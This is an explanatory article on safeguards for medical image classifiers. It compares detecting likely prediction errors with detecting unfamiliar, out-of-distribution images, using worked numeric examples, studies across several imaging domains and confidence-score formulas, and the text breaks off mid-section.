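# Should medical imaging safeguards detect likely errors or unfamiliar images?

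## What can a medical imaging safeguard flag?

A medical image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up photograph of a mole, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "benign" or "malignant". Developers train it on images whose correct classes they know, then test its accuracy on other images from the same collection. Once a hospital installs it, it classifies every image it receives. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as both the main use of such models and a drawback. Some images will fall between two classes or look nothing like the training data, and the classifier will still assign them a class.

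A safeguard decides which of a model's predictions to accept. The standard method is to compute a confidence score for each prediction and compare it with a threshold set by the developer or hospital. A confidence score is any number that should be high when the prediction is trustworthy. The system accepts the prediction unless the score is below the threshold, in which case it withholds the prediction and a clinician reads the image instead. This is called deferral.

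That decision matters more when no radiologist looks at the image. Most tools of this kind run alongside a radiologist, but that has begun to change. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the Berlin company Vara announced European clearance in September 2026 for a system that closes clearly normal breast screening cases without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination. Vara says around 97% of screening images turn out normal, so the group that the system could close by itself is potentially very large, and no human reader would catch a cancer missed in that group.

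### Two labels for one image

A safeguard can aim at two different things. Failure detection means flagging predictions that are likely to be wrong, whatever the cause. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging images that do not come from the distribution of the training data or, less formally, images unlike the ones the model learned from. Each goal corresponds to a yes-or-no label, which a perfect safeguard of that type would reproduce exactly:

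- Failure label: F(x, w) = 1 if ŷ(x, w) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.
- Outlier label: O(x) = 1 if x comes from outside the training distribution, and 0 otherwise.

Here x is the image, y is its true class, and ŷ(x, w) is the class that the model predicts, given its weights w (the numbers that training adjusts). Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, stress that the outlier label takes no account of the classifier, which is why w appears in only one of the two lines. If a laboratory trains two models of different design on the same images, they will make different mistakes, so for some patients the failure label will be 1 under one model and 0 under the other, while the outlier label will be the same for both. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe the same distinction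 using two regions in the space of possible images, a model's "scope", where its answers are correct, and the in-distribution domain, which need not coincide with it.

The failure label is also much easier to determine. Anyone with a labelled test set can run the model and compare its answers with the truth. There is no such procedure for the outlier label. Guérin and colleagues took small photographs of animals and vehicles and made them steadily brighter. Their model's accuracy was 94% at a brightness factor of 1, 80% at 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. Someone has to choose the factor at which the pictures count as outside the training distribution. Researchers mostly follow the convention of counting held-out test images from the training dataset as inside, and images from a different or deliberately altered dataset as outside.

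In a clinic, neither label is available when an image arrives (confirming the diagnosis may require a biopsy), so a safeguard can only estimate one or the other.

### Where the labels part ways

Two labels with two values each give four combinations.

| Combination | Example | Failure label | Outlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and right | A benign mole, photographed at one of the training hospitals; the model's answer is "benign" | 0 | 0 |
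| Familiar and wrong | A malignant lung nodule with the typical look of a benign one, from the same source as the training scans; the answer is "benign" | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar and right | A chest X-ray from a new hospital, blurrier than the training images; the answer is correct anyway | 0 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar and wrong | A knee X-ray that somebody has sent to a chest X-ray model; the answer is a lung disease | 1 | 1 |

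A perfect safeguard of either kind would pass the mole and stop the knee. The knee example comes from the title of *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek et al., 2022), which found that a chest X-ray classifier trained only on the intended kind of image treated other images as if they were that kind, which increased its false positives.

The nodule is the more worrying disagreement. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) examined their models' most confident errors. On lung scans with no shift, they found malignant nodules with benign traits and benign nodules with malignant ones. A perfect OOD detector would not flag any of these errors. They found a similar error in photographs of skin lesions, where one confidently misclassified image lay deep among the benign cases in the model's internal representation of the data. They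 suggest that either the training set had too few lesions of that type or the dataset's label was wrong. Errors in the dataset's labels make the failure labels unreliable too, because a prediction counts as a failure when it disagrees with the dataset.

Deferring the blurry chest X-ray takes up a clinician's time even though the model got it right. This hardly matters for one image, but if a hospital replaces its scanner and every image from the new machine counts as unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector would defer all of them, even if the model were as accurate as before.

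### Counting what gets through

In an invented example, a clinic runs 200 chest X-rays through a model. The model is wrong on 14 of the 170 X-rays from a scanner that its training data covered, and on 6 of the 30 from a new scanner. If nobody intervenes, that makes 20 errors in 200 cases, or 10%.

Suppose the system now uses a confidence score, with a threshold that defers 40 images to clinicians, and the model had 15 of them wrong. Coverage, the share of cases on which the model's output stands, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The five errors left among those 160 are silent failures, which Bungert and colleagues describe as cases in which both the classifier and its confidence score fail. Selective risk, the error rate among the accepted cases, is 5 out of 160, or about 3.1%. (Silent failures make up 2.5% of all 200 cases.) The clinicians have also read 25 images that needed no second look. If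 the clinic raises the threshold until the system defers 100 images, including 18 of the errors, coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 2%, but the number of unneeded readings rises to 82. Summary measures such as AURC average over all possible thresholds.

A perfect failure detector would defer exactly the 20 errors, leaving coverage at 90% and selective risk at zero. A perfect OOD detector would defer exactly the 30 images from the new scanner. Coverage would be 85%, and 14 silent failures would remain among the 170 accepted cases, a selective risk of 8.2%. No real detector of either kind is perfect, and these numbers depend on the mix of cases. If the model had failed on every image from the new scanner and almost none from the old one, the two safeguards would have deferred nearly the same patients.

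### Kinds of unfamiliar image

The kind of unfamiliar image matters, especially whether the model could have given a correct answer to it. Jaeger and colleagues call it a covariate shift when the images look different but still belong to the model's classes, and a new-class shift when an image belongs to none of them.

Image corruption is a covariate shift. Motion blur, noise or bad exposure changes the image but not the patient's diagnosis, so a correct answer is still possible unless the damage has removed the evidence for it. Corruption can also mislead systematically. When Bungert and colleagues brightened a photograph of a malignant skin lesion, the skin looked paler and smoother, as in benign lesions, and the confidence score failed to flag the model's error.

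A change of scanner or hospital, called acquisition shift, has a similar effect. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a team that trains a prostate cancer model on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine, with mostly younger patients, and then deploys it on conventional 1.5-tesla machines. Cancers can be found on scans from both, so the model can be right, but it can also mistake image quality itself for a sign of cancer risk, which the team might not expect. Bungert and colleagues tested a real change of site by keeping the skin images from one American cancer centre out of training. Some malignant lesions from that centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and some of these were silent failures. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, argues that researchers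 have measured how much accuracy a model loses at a new hospital far more often than they have examined how its confidence changes.

Sometimes the machine is the same but the disease looks different, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. Bungert and colleagues simulated this by training a model without two types of skin lesion, one benign and one they classed as malignant, then testing it on those types. Both types still fit the labels "benign" and "malignant", so a correct answer existed. But the new benign lesions had rough skin and irregular outlines, much like the malignant ones in the training set, and the confident errors that the team inspected seem to reflect that resemblance.

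A model's answers may all be correct even when an image shows a disease it was not trained to recognize. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a chest X-ray model on ten findings and held out four others, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A model that must pick one class will always be wrong if the right class is not on its list. Many chest X-ray models, however, answer a separate yes-or-no question for each finding. On an X-ray of a collapsed lung, such a model may correctly answer "no" to all ten findings. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the clinician reads the output as "none of these ten" or "nothing wrong".

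A chest X-ray model cannot give a correct answer for the wrong kind of image, such as a wrist X-ray or an MRI scan. Cao and colleagues distinguish these from badly prepared images, such as a side view sent to a model for frontal views. The answer for a side view could be right, because the patient's disease may well be among those the model can identify. But nobody has validated the model on side views, and a hospital would probably want to reject them as handling mistakes.

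Castro and colleagues also describe two shifts that may not be visible in any single image. In annotation shift, hospitals use different grading scales or annotators with different experience, so the same image has a different correct label in each place. The failure label can then change even though the image is the same. In prevalence shift, a disease becomes more or less common among incoming patients, but each image still looks ordinary.

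### One image or a stream of images

A safeguard that checks images one at a time has little evidence of a change that shows up only across many images. To detect such a change, a hospital needs drift monitoring, which tests whether the images as a group have changed since the model was validated. A check on a single image can defer the case to a clinician before the report leaves the department, which protects that patient. A drift alarm comes after many reports have gone out, and somebody then has to find the cause and perhaps adjust the model or switch it off.

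*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial of Google's mammography system at 12 British screening sites, where it ran on 9,266 cases without influencing care. The trial revealed a distribution shift, so the threshold had to be recalibrated. Deferring a few unusual-looking mammograms would not have made this correction, which applied to the whole deployment.

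Guérin and colleagues point out that "out of distribution" is easier to define for a set of images than for a single image. One can call a set out of distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a limit fixed in advance. This definition is clear, but it depends on the model as well as the images, and it does not determine whether any single image is out of distribution.

### Why there are two lines of research

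The goals of detecting likely errors and unfamiliar images are older than deep learning. In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues trace "ambiguity rejection" to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. In this kind of rejection, the model abstains where the classes overlap, or where it cannot capture the true relation between input and answer. In "novelty rejection", which Dubuisson and Masson called distance rejection in 1993, the model abstains when an example lies too far from the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues treat both ambiguity and novelty as reasons to expect a wrong prediction, so both kinds of rejection began as ways to avoid errors.

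Detecting unfamiliar images and detecting ambiguous ones suit different methods. A designer can put a filter in front of the model that never uses the model's output. Such a filter works with any model, including one already in use, and it is clear why it rejected an image. But it can measure only how closely an image resembles the training set, so in practice designers use it only to detect unfamiliar images. To catch ambiguous cases, the safeguard has to use the model's prediction.

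Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, brought the detection of both likely errors and unfamiliar images into deep learning with a single score, the network's highest class probability. One of their motivating examples was a medical diagnosis model that classifies with high confidence when it should flag a difficult case for a human. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A familiar test image scored higher than a photograph of a scene from another dataset 95% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 87% and 91%. Although the same score worked fairly well for both tasks, Hendrycks and Gimpel described them as "two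 related problems" and reported the results in separate tables. Guérin and colleagues observe that they treated the two simply as separate problems.

Later researchers studied the two problems separately. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" (OOD detection), which became the name of a field, and with showing how to evaluate such detectors. Jaeger and colleagues count it as one of four fields, along with misclassification detection, selective classification and the study of predictive uncertainty, each with its own metrics and baselines. Papers in all four tend to begin by stating much the same goal, to catch a classifier's mistakes before they do harm. But most OOD papers that include a classifier test whether their methods detect outliers instead of the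 classifier's mistakes, and Jaeger and colleagues object that these papers do not justify the substitution.

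## Does spotting unfamiliar images also catch wrong predictions?

Researchers who test safeguards on unfamiliar images mostly hope that a good result means fewer wrong predictions in use. Guérin and colleagues call OOD detection a proxy for the task that matters, "out-of-model-scope detection", which is their term for failure detection. In their view, using this proxy means assuming that a network learns exactly what its training data contains, so it should do well on similar images and badly on all others.

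Model errors are easier to measure than an image's unfamiliarity, so there is little reason to use unfamiliarity as a proxy for them. Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to grade safeguards directly on how well they detect errors. This would take little extra work, because most existing out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors output a score that researchers can compare with the model's errors without changing the detector.

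### Where to draw the line

One of their complaints is that "in-distribution" has no clear boundary. Their brightened photographs, on which the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 38%, show that moving the boundary can roughly halve the number of errors a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector catches. Suppose a safeguard receives 100 pictures at each of the four brightness levels, from the original (factor 1) to the brightest (factor 4), and the model gets about 133 of the 400 wrong. If every brightened picture counts as OOD, a perfect detector catches 127 errors but also throws out 173 correct predictions. If only factors 3 and 4 count, it catches 107 errors and throws out 93 correct predictions. If only factor 4 counts, it catches 62 errors and throws out 38 correct predictions.

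Human judgment doesn't settle which images are out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues discuss a dataset built by having two annotators judge images independently and keeping only those that both called out of distribution. This removes borderline cases from the test, and the images people find strange are not necessarily the ones a network handles poorly. A geometric definition doesn't help much either, because even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images in the mathematical sense, so only the training images themselves are certainly in-distribution. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, accept that the boundary is unclear and define "out of distribution" separately for each of their experiments. They argue that a fixed boundary would presuppose a perfect OOD detector.

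Images from new classes are the clearest case of out-of-distribution data. A dinosaur, for example, is out of distribution for a model that sorts images into ten classes of animals and vehicles that don't include dinosaurs. But heavy corruption can make it unclear whether an image still belongs to a known class. Guérin and colleagues ask whether the brightest version of one of their dog pictures still shows a dog.

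Even with an agreed boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images, the detector can reject correct predictions, like the one on the blurry chest X-ray, and accept wrong ones, like the one on the lung nodule. Rejecting an image from a new class never discards a correct prediction, because the model cannot be right about a class it lacks, but the detector can still accept wrong predictions.

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should do with an image that looks different but belongs to a known class. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) explains that in some OOD tests, the detector should flag every such image. In tests of new-class detection, it should accept every one, so it loses points for flagging an image even when the model misclassified it. In failure detection, it should accept the image only if the model classified it correctly.

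Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024), in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, apply this last rule to tissue images. Developers try to make models cope with new stains and scanners, and a safeguard that rejects every image from a new scanner undoes that work. Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava also criticize an earlier study for treating colorectal tissue in prostate biopsies as something to detect. The two organs lie close together, so both kinds of tissue can turn up in one sample, and this need not change the correct label. When the label stays the same, they would flag only the images that the model gets wrong.

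### What a perfect detector would catch

How much the proxy misses depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of images that are shifted, e_s the model's error rate on those images, and e_t its error rate on the rest. A perfect shift detector flags the shifted images and nothing else, so:

- Share of all errors caught = p·e_s / (p·e_s + (1 − p)·e_t)
- Share of flags that are errors = e_s

If 200 of 1,000 images are shifted (p = 0.2) and a model gets 5% of the 800 familiar ones wrong (e_t = 0.05), it makes 40 errors on the familiar images.

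| Error rate on shifted images | Errors among the 200 flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 190 | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 10% | 20 | 180 | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| 100% | 200 | 0 | 200 of 240 (83%) |

In the top row, the shift does not increase errors, and the detector does no better than picking 200 images at random. If the shift doubles the error rate on unfamiliar images to 10%, a hospital would certainly want to know, but the detector still misses two thirds of all errors, and nine in ten of its flags fall on correct predictions. Unfamiliarity becomes a good proxy for error only when the model gets most unfamiliar images wrong.

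A perfect shift detector accepts every familiar image, so the 40 errors on those images remain in every row. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, is therefore always 40 out of 800, or 5%, and better shift detection cannot lower it. When the model fails on every shifted image, the detector would catch 95% of all errors only if the model's error rate on familiar images fell to about 1.3%, or if that rate stayed at 5% and about half of all incoming images were shifted.

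Measured error rates from pathology fall in the middle of this range. Oh and colleagues trained classifiers on tissue images and then corrupted the test images with blur, colour changes and other faults that occur when laboratories digitize slides. One of their networks dropped from 97.2% accuracy to 90.1% on colorectal tissue. On breast tumours, a network of the same design dropped from 95.1% to 67.4%. If one image in five were corrupted like this, a perfect detector of corruption would catch about 47% of the colorectal errors and 62% of the breast errors. About 10% and 33% of its flags would be errors. (These are rough figures, because the published accuracies give each class equal weight.)

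### A simulated perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues tested the idea on networks trained on three standard datasets of small pictures (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which consists of house numbers). They paired each dataset with nine OOD sets: three of new classes, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three of adversarial attacks, which are pictures altered almost invisibly to make a network fail. Testing these 27 pairings with two network designs gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew where every picture came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and check how many of the network's errors it flagged.

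For new classes, even a detector that perfectly identified unfamiliar images caught a median of less than 93% of errors across scenarios. It caught an even smaller share for altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

A figure near 0.93 depends heavily on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. When the model fails on every unfamiliar picture and the two groups are equally large, the formula above reduces to 1 / (1 + e_t). *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, reports that these networks classify between 73% and 93% of familiar pictures correctly. With equal groups, a perfect detector would then catch between 79% and 93% of the errors. Few clinics would receive half their images from outside the model's classes. If such images made up 2% of the total and the model got 7%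 of the familiar ones wrong, the same detector would catch only 23% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, pair by pair, across the 54 scenarios. The detectors ranked differently on spotting errors than on spotting OOD pictures. Outside-the-Box accepts a picture only if its internal features fall within boxes drawn around those of the training pictures. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on OOD pictures. ReAct, a technique that clips unusually strong signals inside the network, also showed its benefit more clearly when the task was to find errors. A developer who chose a detector from the OOD results alone could easily have picked the wrong one for catching errors.

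The choice of goal also affects how to build a detector. One of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures it had been trained on. An OOD detector should learn to accept these pictures, which are familiar by definition, whereas a failure detector should reject them. When the team removed misclassified training pictures before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of its flags were errors either way. The gain was small but consistent across scenarios, and removing the pictures takes almost no extra effort.

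*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) gives a mathematical reason for the disagreement. The best possible rule for catching errors rejects an image when the probability of its most likely class, max P(y|x), is low. The best possible rule for catching outliers uses the ratio p(x|in) / p(x|out), which compares how likely the image is under the training distribution and under the outlier distribution. For example, a lung nodule might look just like hundreds of nodules in the training set, half of them benign and half malignant. The ratio is high, so the outlier rule accepts the image, but the top class probability is 0.5, so the prediction has only a 50% chance of being right. The paper also finds that OOD methods often make errors harder to detect, because training a model to separate familiar from unfamiliar images pushes the scores of its right and wrong predictions closer together.

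Today's OOD detectors may still be good at catching errors, because they are not perfect OOD detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many of them test whether an image produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction, rather than whether it comes from a different distribution. This is a flaw in OOD detection, but it might help with catching errors, since an unconfident prediction is closer to what an error detector should look for. Finding out requires experiments that measure both OOD detection and error detection on the same model.

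### Fetal ultrasound

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, ran an experiment that separates spotting unfamiliar images from catching wrong predictions. They wanted to safeguard a model that classifies the anatomical plane in a fetal ultrasound image as abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. The usual safeguard would take an uncertainty score from this same model. The team asked whether a model trained for another purpose would work better as a safeguard.

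They used 8,963 images of the four planes from a private dataset called SONAI, along with the technical information stored in each file, to train models for four tasks: identifying the plane, which of three scanners had made the image, what type of ultrasound image it was, and whether the mother was underweight, normal weight, overweight or obese. Nobody needs a model to identify the scanner, since the file already contains this information, but a model trained to do so must learn what images from each machine look like.

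For each task, they tried eight ways of measuring uncertainty. Two used the spread of the model's class probabilities, with and without recalibration. Two added a component trained to predict the model's errors or losses. Two measured how dense the training images are near the new image in the model's internal feature space. The last two compared several predictions for the same image. They trained each combination of task and method from five random starting points, for a total of 160 models.

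They then tested two kinds of shift. To test a shift in image character, they used images of the same four planes from two other datasets. BCNatal came from a different site with similarly advanced scanners, and the other came from African hospitals with fewer resources and simpler machines. To test a shift in anatomy, they used images of other planes from SONAI and BCNatal.

The shift in image character did cause errors. All the plane classifiers were less accurate on BCNatal than on SONAI, and even less accurate on the African images. Uncertainty from the scanner classifiers detected this shift best on both datasets, with almost all eight methods. But for differences in anatomy, the plane classifiers were by far the best at detecting other planes from SONAI. The scanner classifiers were slightly better at detecting other planes from BCNatal, and the team suggests this may be because some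 of those images came from different probes or settings.

Wong and colleagues then let the plane classifier abstain whenever uncertainty was high and measured its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all levels of coverage. On both image-character shifts, abstaining based on the scanner classifier's uncertainty generally gave lower accuracy than abstaining based on the plane classifier's own uncertainty, although they had expected the best shift detectors to do best here too.

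Their explanation is that training to recognize scanners makes a model sensitive to texture and noise, which vary between machines. But the plane classifier may still be right about an image from a different machine. A model trained to name planes is less sensitive to the machine and seems to learn more about which planes are hard to tell apart. The scanner classifier's uncertainty also doesn't depend on the plane classifier's prediction, so it can't directly separate that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

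The team acknowledges that it tested only common methods that start from a classifier, though it doubts that any method would be best in every setting. Some of the eight methods respond to image noise as well as unfamiliarity. The team defends including them because blur and low resolution could count as noise. It reported abstention only for shifts in image character, where a correct answer always existed. If it had included images from other anatomical planes, every one accepted would have been an error, and detectors that are good at spotting unfamiliar anatomy would have scored better. The result is therefore strongest for the most ordinary problem, a familiar body part imaged on an unfamiliar machine.

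### Skin, breast and eye images

Other teams have used both of the measures that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported. The failure AUROC is how often a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one, and the OOD AUROC is how often a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 on either.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained one set of models on skin photographs without rulers and another on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They used images with rulers or annotations as the unfamiliar ones and graded 16 scores on both goals. Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, added a module to a classifier that detects glaucoma in eye photographs. The module produces two scores, one meant to reflect noise or ambiguity in the image and the other gaps in what the model has learned. Their unfamiliar images came from PAPILA,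 another glaucoma dataset, whose images have lower contrast and a reddish tone.

| Study and images | Score | OOD AUROC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony and Kamnitsas, breast ultrasound | Highest class probability | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| | Mahalanobis distance | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Anthony and Kamnitsas, skin | Highest class probability | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| | Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 |
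| Xu and Fan, eye | Image-noise score | 0.379 | 0.870 |
| | Model-gap score | 0.877 | 0.769 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. On breast ultrasound, it detected annotations well but was nearly useless for finding errors. On skin photographs, the gap was much narrower, and its failure AUROC was only 0.019 below that of the highest class probability. None of the 16 scores exceeded a failure AUROC of 0.71 on either dataset, so even the better error detectors were not very good.

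The sharpest reversal is in the eye results, where the best error detector had an OOD AUROC of 0.379. That is worse than guessing, so the detector tended to assign higher confidence to the unfamiliar photographs than to the familiar ones. This could be a serious fault or no fault at all, depending on how often the classifier was wrong on PAPILA. Xu and Fan tested error detection only on familiar images, so we can't tell which from their experiment.

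Anthony and Kamnitsas also tested a safeguard that discards low-scoring predictions. Scoring by Mahalanobis distance left fewer unfamiliar images, but accuracy on the remaining images could be lower than with no safeguard. Scoring by class probability raised accuracy but hardly reduced the proportion of unfamiliar images.

Accuracy can also mislead. For each of the 478 images with a ruler or annotation, the researchers made a second version by covering the marking with pixels from elsewhere in the same image, then ran the model again. Some predictions were correct only when the marking was visible. These predictions made up a larger share of the unfamiliar images after the class-probability safeguard filtered them than before. Accepting them counts as a success for a failure detector because the predictions are correct. But if doctors at another hospital place rulers beside different kinds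 of lesion, the same model may start to fail. A test that only counts errors on today's images can't detect this risk, which is the best argument in these studies for caring about unfamiliar images even when the predictions are correct.

OOD detectors do not necessarily detect the markings that reduce a classifier's accuracy most. Anthony and colleagues trained skin lesion classifiers on photographs without ink and tested them on photographs where clinicians had marked the skin in various colours. Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Across the colours, the loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink, though this is a rough estimate based on a handful of colours. Ink that was more similar to the lesion was easier to detect, with an OOD AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

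### Where the two goals agree

The goals don't always conflict. Xu and Fan also tested their glaucoma classifier on everyday photographs from CIFAR-10. The image-noise score, their best detector of errors, was also better at detecting these unfamiliar images, with an OOD AUROC of 0.983 against 0.898 for the model-gap score. The same score can therefore suit both goals when the unfamiliar images are very different, but not when they come from another eye clinic.

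Whether the same score is best at both spotting unfamiliar images and catching errors can also depend on the network. Oh and colleagues left some tissue classes out of training and tested how well various scores detected them. They also tested how well the scores picked out errors on corrupted images of known classes, using a measure that is 100% for a perfect ranking and around zero for a useless one. On breast tumours, they compared the highest class probability with ViM, which combines the model's outputs with a measure of how unusual the image's features are. In a vision transformer first trained on everyday photographs, ViM was the best single-model score for unseen classes, with an OOD AUROC of 0.790 against 0.686 for the class probability, but it was worse at catching errors, at 21% against 42%. In a network of a different design first trained on millions of tissue images, ViM was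 the best single-model score for both tasks, at 0.864 against 0.794 for unseen classes and 37% against 34% for errors.

On colorectal tissue, averaging four vision transformers and measuring the uncertainty of the result also served both goals. It detected unseen classes with an OOD AUROC of 0.907, better than any score from a single transformer of this kind. On errors it reached 74.9%, almost the same as the best single-transformer score, at 75.1%. This approach requires training and running four models. These results suggest that one safeguard can do both jobs, but a developer could not have predicted which combination would work from the score's name alone.

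In one lung cancer study, detecting unfamiliar images and detecting likely errors complemented each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, built a system using models that distinguish two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. It rejects slides that don't belong, such as those from other organs, then abstains from diagnosing lung patients whose cancer type remains unclear. On lung patients alone, with a target error rate of 5%, it abstained on about 15 patients, and the number misclassified fell from 14 to fewer than 4. The team then added an equal number of slides from other cancers. Without the safeguards, the models often labelled these slides as lung cancer, but the full system kept the error rate it had achieved on lung slides alone.

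This is the bottom row of the earlier table, where the model fails on everything unfamiliar. Without any safeguard, one of the models classified 84% of lung patients correctly. In an even mix of lung and foreign cases, a perfect detector of foreign slides would catch roughly 86% of that model's errors. The rest would be misclassified lung patients, whom the detector accepts and abstention is meant to catch. Abstention also depends on rejecting foreign slides, because the statistical method that holds the error rate to its target assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the ones used to set it up.

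### Failure detection still needs unfamiliar images

Distribution shifts remain a problem even when the goal is to detect failures. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of failure detection, which they say researchers rarely do. *TrustLoRA* (2025) criticizes OOD detection because it "blindly accepts" misclassified images of known classes, but it also shows that changes in appearance make a model's right and wrong predictions much harder to tell apart. A failure detector's scores can therefore become less reliable when errors become more frequent.

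A safeguard also needs a threshold below which it rejects a prediction. Dang and colleagues studied how to choose this threshold for detecting wrong predictions, using the same three image datasets, 24 combinations of dataset, network and detector, and nine kinds of unfamiliar image. They set thresholds using familiar images alone, familiar images plus examples of the shift to be tested, familiar images plus a collection of other shifts, or all of these together. They then measured how well each threshold separated right from wrong predictions under the tested shift.

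Thresholds worked best when set with examples of the shift the model would later face. But a safeguard exists largely to deal with problems nobody foresaw, and a team that had such examples would normally train the model on them. Adding a broad collection of other shifts did not work as well, because it spread out the scores of both right and wrong predictions and put the threshold in the wrong place. Including the later shift in that collection made no measurable difference, because the other examples diluted it.

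If a team doesn't know what kinds of images to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend using only familiar pictures and choosing the threshold that best balances the share of errors caught against the share of correct predictions kept. They tested no medical images, and they suggest that a narrower collection, closer to the expected problem, might work better than their broad one.

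## What do confidence and distance scores measure?

A safeguard compares a score with a threshold. Most scores come from either the class probabilities a classifier outputs or its features, the intermediate numbers it computes from an image to choose a class. Papers on OOD detection use both kinds of score, often in the same results table, although they measure different things.

### Scores from the class probabilities

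A classifier with K classes first computes one number per class, called a logit and written here as f_1 to f_K. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

- p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score, is the largest of these, max p_k, or 0.67 here. It measures how much probability the model assigns to its chosen class relative to the other classes on its list.

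Softmax probabilities compare only the classes on the model's list. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so a model with little evidence for any class can look as confident as one with plenty. A score of 0.67 also doesn't necessarily mean a 67% chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the probability is misleading when read on its own, because networks also assign high probabilities to their mistakes. The score is useful only because mistakes tend to get lower values than correct predictions.

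Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities instead of just the largest:

- H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Because entropy is high when confidence is low, a safeguard uses negative entropy as the confidence score. With two classes, this score ranks images in the same order as the maximum probability, but with three the order can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

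Entropy does not depend on which class is correct. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, point out that a model with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 has the same entropy whether the first or second class is correct. The maximum probability is also the same in both cases, at 0.65.

### Several predictions for one image

A single network gives one set of probabilities, which can depend on accidents of training. Two common methods collect several sets for the same image and average them. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and randomly switches off some of its units on each run. A deep ensemble uses several networks, which developers train from different random starting points. If p_1 to p_T are now the T sets of probabilities and p̄ is their average, the safeguard can use the maximum or the entropy of p̄ as before. It can also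 split the entropy into two parts:

- H(p̄) = average of H(p_t) + mutual information

The first part, aleatoric uncertainty, is how uncertain each individual prediction is, which in theory comes from ambiguity in the data. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is how much the predictions disagree, which should shrink as the training set grows.

Suppose four networks each give a lesion a 50% chance of being malignant. The average is 50%, its entropy is 0.69, and the mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, is zero. Now suppose two networks put the chance at 99% and the other two at 1%. The average and its entropy are the same, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so the mutual information is 0.64. Someone who wants to catch errors would worry about both lesions. Someone looking for unfamiliar images would worry more about the second, on the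 theory that networks make similar predictions for the kinds of images that were common in their training data and different predictions for other kinds.

The extra predictions do not always help much. Anthony and Kamnitsas ran each skin photograph through a network 100 times with dropout, but this did not make the maximum probability any better at detecting rulers. Using an ensemble raised the maximum probability's OOD AUROC only to 0.499. Networks trained on the same photographs can all be wrongly confident about the same images.

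### Learning to predict errors

A developer can also train a second network to estimate when the first is wrong. Corbière and colleagues built one called ConfidNet, which is trained to predict the true-class probability. This is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, whether or not it chose that class.

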